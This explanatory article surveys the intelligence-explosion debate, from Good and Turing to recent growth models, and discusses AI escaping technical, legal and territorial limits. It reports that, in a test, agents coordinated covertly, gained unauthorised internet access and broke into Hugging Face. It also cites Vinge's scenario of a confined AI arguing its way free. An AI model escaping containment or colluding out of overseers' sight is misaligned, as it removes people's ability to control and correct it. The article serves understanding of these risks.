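# The intelligence explosion: could advanced AI outrun national governments and human control?

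## What is an intelligence explosion, and what might AI escape from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up its own development so much that years of progress happen in months or less. AI systems that are good at AI research would help build better ones, which would do the research faster, and so on. Nobody has yet seen this happen. Much of the worry is that machines far more capable than people might escape or outgrow the limits that engineers and governments had set for them.

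### Good and Turing

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965). His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

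Good was enthusiastic about ultraintelligent machines, and his paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Much of the paper is about how brains handle meaning, because he thought engineers would have to understand the brain better before they could build such a machine. He guessed that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which is a fair description of today's AI. He declined to guess what its successors would be like, since machines would design them. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow now looks too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion might not follow if new ideas become harder to find as research goes on.

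Alan Turing had raised the question of control fourteen years earlier, and without any explosion. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, was speaking on *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme made in Manchester on which a guest's talk opened a panel discussion. He argued that thinking machines, once they existed, would not take long to outstrip human powers. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage people should expect the machines to take control, he said, and he referred his listeners to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*. (In the novel the machines never do take control, as *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes.)

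Later writers cite both Turing and Good as founders of the subject, but the two men predicted different things. Turing expected people to lose control even without an intelligence explosion, since his argument doesn't depend on machines redesigning themselves. Good expected an explosion but thought people might still be in charge afterward.

### The technology in question

Neither man had such a machine to examine. Today's debate is mostly about one technology, the AI model, a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as text or code. What a model does depends on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in a network of simulated neurons. An algorithm, not a programmer, sets these numbers during training, adjusting them to reduce the model's errors as it works through an enormous number of examples. The *International AI Safety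 Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Even then, developers cannot fully predict what they will get. In the essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes AI as something that people grow more than they design.

Running a model means giving a trained model inputs and collecting its outputs. Compute is the hardware and processing developers need to train, run and experiment on models. Most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a code editor or web browser to carry out a task over many steps, with little or no human supervision.

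Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute it takes to reach a given level of ability. It rises when researchers find better methods, even if the chips stay the same. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure, the compute needed to train a model to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI built in 2019. Better methods cut that requirement by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

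Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies as its compute allows, so AI researchers might multiply in a way that human ones cannot. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimated how large such a workforce could be. They estimated that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate around ten trillion tokens (short fragments of text) a day. On a test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they counted as one researcher's working day. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error in either direction gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate depends on the large assumption that AI systems as good as expert researchers would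 need no more compute to run than current systems do.

### What counts as an explosion

The definition at the top of this section comes from Chan and colleagues, a group that includes academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior people at AI companies, among them Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The definition depends on how much progress happens in a given period of calendar time, which they admit is hard to measure precisely.

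Cunningham and colleagues, mostly economists, use the same term much more strictly, only for AI capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Some equations have this property. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, for instance, infinitely many doublings would take only twice as long as the first. No physical process can do that, since chips run only so fast and some problems have to be solved in sequence. The looser definition is therefore the one to use for real events, and a forecaster can accept an explosion in that sense while rejecting one in the stricter sense.

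An intelligence explosion is often confused with related ideas, including recursive self-improvement. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next, whether or not progress accelerates, but usage varies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the phrase to AI that merely contributes to faster AI research, which is already happening. A month later, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reserved it for a system that can design and develop its own successor autonomously, which Anthropic says has not happened yet.

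Full automation of AI research means that machines do all the work of inventing, testing and building new models. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish AI's ability to do this work from its actual use. AI might match human researchers at equal cost while companies kept employing people because of regulation or slow adoption. Full automation would not guarantee acceleration, because progress could still slow if each discovery were harder than the last.

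Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every intellectual task. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level, which could take weeks or decades. According to the Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026), people who speak of a "fast take-off" expect superintelligence soon after AI starts building its own successors. An intelligence explosion would be one route to a fast takeoff, but it might also stop early. Chan and colleagues accept that any such acceleration must eventually meet computational and physical limits, and they do not know how much progress is possible before then. They also expect that AI could be superhuman in some fields long before it is superhuman in general.

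### Software and chips

AI could speed up its own progress by advancing software or hardware, though hardware advances take much longer. Software advances improve the data, algorithms, code and working methods used to build AI. Hardware advances provide more chips or better ones. AI already helps engineers design chips, and AI-controlled robots might eventually help make them, but new chips must still be manufactured and installed in data centres, and manufacturing and construction usually take years. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately on machines it already owns.

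This is why Chan and colleagues focus on what they call a software-driven intelligence explosion, which comes from software advances alone. It needs what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI keeps speeding up AI progress with no growth in human labour or in compute for training. They roughly calculated that the feedback was not yet strong enough for that in September 2026, though it seemed to be strengthening. An explosion that also needed more or better chips would start more slowly and be easier for outsiders to see, since factories and power stations are hard to hide. Governments might learn of a software-driven explosion late, because it could begin with internal deployment, meaning a company's use of an AI system in its own work, often before the public can use it.

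### Speed and escape

Two claims usually appear together in this debate, but a person can consistently believe either one and deny the other. The speed claim is that a loop of self-improvement could soon make AI far more capable than humans. The escape claim is that such AI would then get free of the technical limits, laws and national borders meant to contain it.

AI could escape human control without an intelligence explosion. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, however long that takes. They also describe passive loss of control, where people come to rely so heavily on AI for decisions and other important functions that human control erodes. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists competitive pressure and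 strong trust in AI decisions among the causes. A bank might let software approve its loans because its rivals do, and a ministry might then let software draft its budget, each acting sensibly at every step. This process wouldn't require AI to rebel, and forty years of moderate progress would give it more time to run than a rapid explosion would.

AI systems can also break particular limits well before any intelligence explosion. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Chan and colleagues report that agents in the group coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This failure of containment happened while AI was progressing at its ordinary pace, though it fell far short of a permanent loss of control.

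Rapid AI progress without escape from human control is harder to illustrate because nobody has experienced it, so the case that it could happen rests on argument. Anthropic sketches a future in which AI systems build their own successors, and leaves open how it ends. The systems might be well enough aligned, meaning disposed to act as people intend, to solve the remaining safety problems themselves, or to halt development if they could not. Or the occasional misalignment in present models could compound from one generation to the next until people lost control. Pachocki likewise separates the problem of automating AI research from that of keeping people part of the process, which he considers the core challenge. Both sources come from companies that are trying to build such systems, so they have a stake in the hope that control can survive. Still, neither treats speed alone as enough to ensure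 safety or rule it out.

The claims are separate but related. Rapid progress would leave less time to notice and correct a fault. It would also push people out of the research, and Chan and colleagues argue that this would erode the expertise people need to recognise that something had gone wrong. Evidence for the speed claim therefore makes escape more likely without establishing it, and evidence against it is only partly reassuring.

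### Three kinds of framework

A framework, in the broad sense, is any set of limits on an AI system. This debate concerns three kinds of limits, and AI could get past each in a different way.

Technical limits act on the system itself. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, monitor what they do, and restrict their access to the internet and files (sandboxing). They also rely on being able to switch a system off. Here "escape" has close to its everyday meaning. In the Hugging Face case, for example, software got out of the space its operators had assigned to it.

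Law acts on people and organisations. A statute can oblige a company to test a model or report an accident, and a court can fine the company if it does not. Companies also have their own safety rules. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such rules in 2025, and note that most of this activity remains voluntary. Even if no system misbehaves, AI could outrun the law if capabilities change faster than legislators can write rules, or if the important work takes place in internal deployment that the rules do not adequately cover.

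The last limit is territorial. A state can enforce its decisions on companies and data centres inside its borders much more easily than on those outside them. A model's weights are numbers, so unlike a factory, they can be copied across a border. Once a developer publishes an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, no government can recall it. The copies still need chips to run on, however, and those chips are housed in buildings on some state's territory. Borders also make it harder to pause AI development. Anthropic argues that a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop, each able to check that the others had done so.

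These limits can fail separately. An AI system might stay within every technical limit and obey its owner perfectly, yet still give that owner the means to overwhelm a court, a parliament or a neighbouring state. Chan and colleagues observe that the checks within and between states work only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others.

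## Does it follow that machines as clever as us would build far cleverer ones?

Good went from the first ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence that relies on several assumptions. Anyone who doubts the conclusion needs to know which of them to doubt. Chalmers (2010), a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, separated these assumptions in *The Singularity*. He used "singularity" to mean the kind of explosion Good described.

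### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. Human-level AI is at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, his label for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
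2. If there is human-level AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops people or machines from using the abilities they have. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so a person could accept the whole argument and still expect a slow takeoff.

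Chalmers has two main arguments for expecting human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, which engineers should eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, ought to manage it faster. In 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, and he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Progress since then has made the premise that people will build it much easier to believe.

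The step from human-level AI to AI+, meaning AI more intelligent than humans, depends on how engineers reach human level. Chalmers asks whether their method would be extendible, meaning easy to improve so that it produces more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level minds, but improving the act of conception does not make children more intelligent. Brain simulation has a similar drawback, because a more accurate simulation would only match the original brain more closely. Machine learning is more promising because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading models all come from machine learning.

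The step from AI+ to AI++ comes from Good. If AI₁, the first machine cleverer than its designer, beats its designer by some margin, it should be able to design an AI₂ that beats AI₁ by at least the same margin. AI₂ then designs AI₃, and so on. Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Good left this repetition implicit. Chalmers suggests treating the margin as a ratio, because an endless series of small steps might otherwise never add up to much. With a margin of 10%, it would take 49 generations to multiply the starting level by a hundred.

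The chain depends on the assumption that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis only has to hold for one family of designs that people are able to start, and for enough generations to reach AI++.

The argument doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, which some philosophers doubt exists. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, for instance, questions the habit of ranking all minds on such a scale. Chalmers suggests basing the argument instead on a specific ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. If better programmers can build still better programmers, programming ability will explode, and so will any other ability that rises with it. This leaves open how many other abilities would. Chalmers thinks the capacity to do science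 is more likely to rise with programming ability than the capacity to be happy.

### What could defeat the argument

Chalmers lists the ways in which an explosion might fail to happen, and says how seriously he takes each of them.

| Obstacle | How it would prevent an explosion | Chalmers's view |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit | Human intelligence is already close to the highest level possible | Unlikely, since evolution would have to have stopped near the limit by chance |
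| No takeoff point | Cleverer minds are possible, but people cannot build one | Unlikely, at least for abilities such as programming |
| Diminishing returns | Each gain in intelligence is smaller than the last | Perhaps the most serious obstacle in the structure of the problem |
| Weak correlation | Programming ability explodes, but the abilities people care about do not | An open question, though he expects enough of them to follow |
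| Disaster or shortage | War, accident, or a lack of energy or money halts the work | Possible, though energy should last for many generations of machines |
| Unwillingness or prevention | People ban the work, or AI+ systems decline to build successors | The most likely defeater |

A machine might decline to build a cleverer successor because it had worked out that the successor would not serve its interests. The cadets and staff of West Point, the US military academy, thought a ban by people less likely when Chalmers discussed it with them. They agreed that the United States would not try to stop the research, because stopping would raise the chances of a foreign power getting there first. Vinge (1993) had already argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that a law against such machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". These predictions assume that rivals cannot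 trust each other, so they would be much weaker if rivals could make an agreement and check that it was kept.

Vernor Vinge was a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, and this essay, written for a NASA symposium, helped make "singularity" a common word. He used it slightly differently from Chalmers, to mean the point at which "our models must be discarded". He argued that people outpaced evolution because they can try out ideas in their heads, while natural selection works only through trials in the world. Machines that ran such mental trials far faster than people could would outpace us in the same way, and forecasts based on the human past would become useless. He thought science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first. They had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead, but now they felt "an opaque wall across the future" much closer than that. Vinge said he would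 be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away.

He nevertheless made predictions about the future he said was unpredictable. He predicted, for example, that physical confinement would fail because a mind that thought a million times faster than its keepers would have subjective years to devise advice that would also set it free. He also expected that the world afterward could be "pretty bad" for people. If prediction does break down, confident pessimism is as hard to justify as confident optimism. Even if the arrival of AI++ would make the future unpredictable, that is no reason to expect it to arrive.

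### A designer that never stops improving

If returns diminish, machines that design their own successors can keep improving without ever becoming far cleverer. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some agreed scale of design ability and builds a successor that scores 110. The successor is a better designer, but the easy improvements are gone, so the machine it builds scores only 5 points higher. The next gain is 2.5 points and the one after that 1.25, each half the last. The total gain is 18.75 points after four rounds and 19.98 after ten. After n rounds it is 20 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ), which approaches 20, twice the first gain, but never reaches it. The score therefore stays below 120 however many rounds the machines complete.

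Each machine in this series can design a cleverer one, just as Good said, but there is still no explosion. His inference needs a further claim about how big the improvements are.

The gains might not halve each time. If each gain were 90% of the one before, the total would approach 100 points and the machines would end up at nearly twice their starting score. If every gain were 10 points, the score would eventually pass any level. Shrinking gains can also add up without limit. Gains of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on (10 divided by the round number) would do so, though it would take more than 12,000 rounds to gain 100 points.

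Working faster would not raise the limit on the machines' intelligence. Even if the rounds sped up so much that the machines completed infinitely many in a finite time, they would still score under 120. Vinge made a similar point by asking whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. Speed might still matter a great deal. Chalmers argues that a modest gain in intelligence combined with a large gain in speed would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion.

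### Yudkowsky on reinvesting intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the same problem as one about investment. Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that has long warned about superintelligence. He asks how much intelligence a mind would gain if it used its intelligence to make itself more intelligent, then used the gains in the same way.

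His illustration is the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in such a reaction leads, on average, to k new neutrons. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down 28 minutes later. A small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without that delay, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium, but he uses the example to show how much can depend on whether a return is slightly below 1, slightly above it or far above it, and he sketches a future for each case.

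In the "fizzle", each further step in performance requires exponentially more computing. Engineers might build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that millions of copies achieve little more than one, because the easy discoveries have already been made. In the "combustion", AI joins a world economy already full of clever people reinvesting what they earn, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky associates this view with the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the economy's doubling time might fall to between a month and a year. Yudkowsky himself expects the "explosion". He argues that farming, science and computers brought large returns even though nobody could use them to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons, and that an AI could use its returns to make the equivalent improvements to itself.

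Yudkowsky also appeals to human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so increasing intelligence does not seem to have become steeply harder for natural selection on the way to humans. This is some evidence against the fizzle, but it concerns natural selection rather than machines designing machines, and only brains no cleverer than ours. Yudkowsky calls the short version of the argument badly oversimplified. He does not estimate k for AI, and treats the size of the returns as an open problem.

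### Chollet on bodies and cultures

Another objection is that intelligence is not something a machine could increase by itself. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming toolkit, made this case in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued against the idea of a "brain in jar" that can become arbitrarily intelligent whatever its situation. He suggested that a new human brain placed in an octopus might not survive more than a few days, because it comes with built-in expectations of hands, a mouth and a moving head. Children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence. And according to a mathematical result called the "no free lunch" theorem, no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems. Chollet concluded that general intelligence does not exist.

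Yudkowsky answered these claims in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepts that the theorem is true, but says it averages over every possible world, including worlds without any pattern, and ours has patterns. Suppose a coin has come up heads a thousand times in a row. A predictor that treats every possible sequence as equally likely still gives even odds on the next toss. A simple rule from the eighteenth century does better because it learns how often heads comes up. After four heads and no tails, for example, it puts the chance of tails at one in six. People do better still because they also notice patterns, such as a repeating sequence of one head and two tails. None of these predictors is perfectly general, but each copes with more of the real world than the one before. Yudkowsky argues that people are more general than octopuses in this sense,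 and that something could be more general than people.

As for bodies, people did not evolve to drive cars or fly planes, yet they learn to do both, and they could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console. The point about culture is weaker than it seems, because human children have always grown up among other people, so there was no selection pressure for a mind that could do without them. Yudkowsky's best example is the board game Go, which human masters learn from teachers and centuries of recorded games. The program AlphaGo Zero learned without either, by playing against itself, and was far beyond human players in three days.

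Go is an unusually favorable case, though, because the rules settle who has won, so a program can play millions of games and learn from each entirely inside a computer. A researcher with a new idea for training AI has to run an experiment, which takes chips and time. Chollet's emphasis on the environment therefore keeps some force, and he puts the point better in an interview, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, where he accepts that self-improving systems are real but says they do not typically explode, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. His claim is about rates of growth, and it could hold even for a perfectly general machine.

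### Thorstad on growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, focuses on rates of growth. He is willing to grant that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level, but he denies that anyone has shown that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate until it was orders of magnitude above ours. Fast growth often looks unstoppable while it lasts. Under a well-known model from 1960, the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

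His main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish near the surface are caught first and the deeper, warier ones remain. Drug research, farming and chip design have all followed this pattern. Machines would face the same difficulty, because it lies in the problem and not in whoever is working on it. Bottlenecks would slow progress further. If engineers could speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but couldn't speed up the rest, the whole process would run at most ten times faster.

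He also thinks people mistake growth in computing for growth in intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and few would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

Chalmers anticipated the worry about diminishing returns. He thought a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs that raised the next generation's intelligence by more than 10%. Even among people, a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can be the difference between inventing a computer and inventing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this evidence is "local rather than global". It comes from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, and doesn't show whether later gains would be as large. Chalmers also shifts from intelligence to design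 ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. Thorstad is right that the example cannot support a claim about dozens of generations.

Whether his case rules out an intelligence explosion depends on the size of the explosion. He accepts that diminishing returns may be no great threat to research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. An explosion that compressed a few years of progress into a few months, and then stopped, might fall within that range. In *Rebooting the singularity* (2025), the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and the researcher Tom Davidson draw a similar distinction between weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. Machine researchers could also multiply, and more researchers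 would make more discoveries for a while, even as each discovery became harder to make.

How much more they would catch is disputed. When the paper was presented online, a reader objected that a thousand copies of one AI are not worth a thousand different researchers. The reply was a thought experiment about a talented engineer called Ava. Copies of Ava could retrain and come up with new ideas, whereas a company that kept hiring real people would have to accept less and less able ones. The reader answered that a company staffed entirely by Avas would have all her blind spots, but neither side had data on this.

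### One mind or a society

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), written by three members of a research team at Google, starts close to the reader's complaint about Ava. It rejects the picture of a single vast mind raising itself to godlike intelligence and argues that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining minds. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and language let each generation build on what the last had learned. Writing and bureaucracy went further. The Sumerian system of grain accounts was cleverer than the scribe who kept them, in the sense that he did not understand what it did for the economy.

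Evans and colleagues draw their AI evidence from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In earlier work, they found that two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, produced something like an argument among several people with different viewpoints who question and correct one another. Nobody had trained the models to do this, but training that rewarded only correct answers made it more common. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. Evans and colleagues expect the next intelligence explosion to come from billions of people working with an even larger number of AI agents, which can already copy themselves, divide up a task and merge the results.

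This also weakens Chollet's objection about culture. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they start with much of what a child has to learn from other people.

The social picture, however, is a weaker objection to an explosion than its authors suggest. They say that worrying about one giant mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist", but not all the older writers' arguments depended on one mind. Vinge listed large computer networks, together with their users, among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. Yudkowsky chose the word "agency" to include well-coordinated groups, and in his reply to Chollet he said it hardly matters whether a hundred agents or one is at work if the whole pursues its goals coherently. Competition might even speed up an explosion. Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), expects that free agents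 competing for computing resources would evolve to be more and more intelligent.

The number of minds matters more for control. A society of agents can contain rivals that check one another, and Evans and colleagues want to build in such checks by having some AI systems audit others, much as courts review governments. A million copies that all work for one company would offer little such protection. People who remained part of the system might also slow it down, though Evans and colleagues don't estimate by how much. They also say the intelligence explosion is "already here", meaning that minds are already combining in new ways. That could be true even if no one is making years of progress in months.

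### The premise that carries the weight

Most of the argument rests on the proportionality thesis. Human-level AI and AI+ could both exist without an explosion, as the designer stuck below 120 shows. Whether real gains would shrink like that designer's depends on how quickly the remaining problems in AI research get harder and how much better each new system is at solving them. Those are facts about a particular field at a particular time, so we can't work them out from the meaning of "cleverer", and the answer could change from one generation of machines to the next.

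The thesis has had surprisingly little attention for something so important. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answered 26 commentaries on his article and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis. AI researchers often take it for granted too. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. All but two were comfortable talking about an explosion as though it would follow naturally from automating AI research, though the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading AI companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to talk, so they may have been unusually interested in the idea.

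For years of progress to fit into months, the returns from AI improving AI would have to stay high for enough rounds to produce that progress, but not indefinitely. We can find out whether they do by measuring how much AI systems add to AI research.

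## What decides whether self-improvement speeds up or dies out?

A company that fully automated its AI research would almost immediately gain a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, by Chan and colleagues' rough estimate. But the first automated workforce might be much weaker. According to Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for the research group Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an early system might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Ten million copies of it would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

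Adding 20 million good researchers would speed up research, but after that the pace could rise, hold steady or fall. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, while the remaining discoveries would get harder to make. Progress would keep accelerating only if the workforce grew faster than the difficulty of new discoveries.

### A toy model

Forethought illustrates this with a model in which all progress consists of writing papers. It starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough new ideas to halve the computing power an AI researcher needs, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

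Suppose the next halving takes six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The one after that takes 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The work triples each time but the workforce only doubles, so progress slows.

Now suppose the number of papers rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. The first doubling of the workforce takes 2 months, the second 1.5, and the third about 1.1. The endless series of doublings takes 8 months in total, at which point the number of researchers in the model becomes infinite.

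The dividing line between speeding up and dying out is where the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time. Twice as many researchers then have twice as much work to do, so every doubling takes two months.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues express the same contest in an equation that economists use to study innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The sign ^ means "to the power of". A is a single number for the quality of the AI's algorithms and other software, and dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising. E is the effective amount of research labour. λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the labour doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.7, doubling the labour multiplies the speed by only 2^0.7, or about 1.6, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

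It is easier to see what happens in percentage terms. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

Doubling the research labour multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Doubling the software quality divides it by 2^β, because the easier ideas have gone.

After full automation, these two doublings happen together. If better software halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many. This means that E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting kA in place of E gives:

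growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Researchers usually compare λ and β using the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises, and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, A grows at a constant percentage rate.

The ratio r is also roughly the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research ever done doubles. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 when the number of papers triples and about 1.7 when it rises by half.

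An r of exactly 1 would be quite a coincidence. Forethought suggests people might still keep progress near that line by putting up barriers when it seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, as governments did with lockdowns during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Two worked cases

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of very uncertain estimates from three branches of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

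For comparison, suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1.0. Each doubling then takes 2^0.3, or about 1.23, times as long as the last.

| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = 0.7, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | 1.39 | 0.70 |
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Sixth doubling | 1.2 months | 12.7 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 23.8 months |
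| All nine doublings | about 17 months | about 107 months |
| Growth rate afterward | 11 times faster than at the start | 6.5 times slower than at the start |

Nine doublings multiply software quality by 512. The accelerating loop completes them in 17 months, and by then it makes a year's worth of progress at today's pace in about five weeks. In the same 17 months, the fading loop completes only three doublings, an eightfold gain. It never stops, but it takes almost nine years to complete all nine.

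A fading loop could still be very fast for a while. Both cases start at today's pace and leave out any jump in speed when the automated workforce arrives. Forethought guesses that this jump might cut the doubling time to a month or two. In its example of a fading loop, with r at 0.7, the first doubling takes one month and the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Together, the five doublings make about a thirtyfold improvement in ten months.

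Rapid progress is poor evidence that a loop can sustain itself, because a company can speed up its progress by spending more on chips and staff without pushing the feedback across the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a related model.

In Forethought's example, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, rather than 23%, even though r is 0.7 in both cases. The ratio λ/β determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, while the difference λ − β determines how sharply it does so. Forethought's calculation in effect sets λ at 1 and β at about 1.43, so the gap between them is wider.

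This also matters for the 17-month figure, because a λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that crowding limits the gain to a doubling, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) allows no λ above 1. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, progress would still accelerate, but each doubling would take 82% as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months. The prediction that progress will accelerate is more reliable than the predicted date, though neither is very reliable.

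The value of r can also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves some parts of the work until the parts it cannot help with become a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad described. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most become twice as efficient.

### How the equations reach infinity

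If the doublings continued forever, each taking 76% as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months. The designer that never got past a score of 120 had shrinking gains, which added up to a finite improvement. Here the waiting times shrink instead, so the improvement would become infinite by a finite date, a point mathematicians call a singularity.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) imagined a community of human and artificial computer scientists that kept buying more machines on a fixed yearly budget. In this scenario, the price of computing fell faster as the community grew, halving every four years when it was the size of the human computer science community and every two years when it was twice that size.

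In Ray Solomonoff's equations, the community became infinite in finite time on any budget. This took 4.6 years if a year's budget could buy the equivalent of all human computer scientists at the starting price, and 21.5 years with a hundredth of that budget. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, writing that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. He predicted instead that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. He compared the effect to introducing relativity, aeroplanes, lasers, computers and the rest of a century's advances in a single year.

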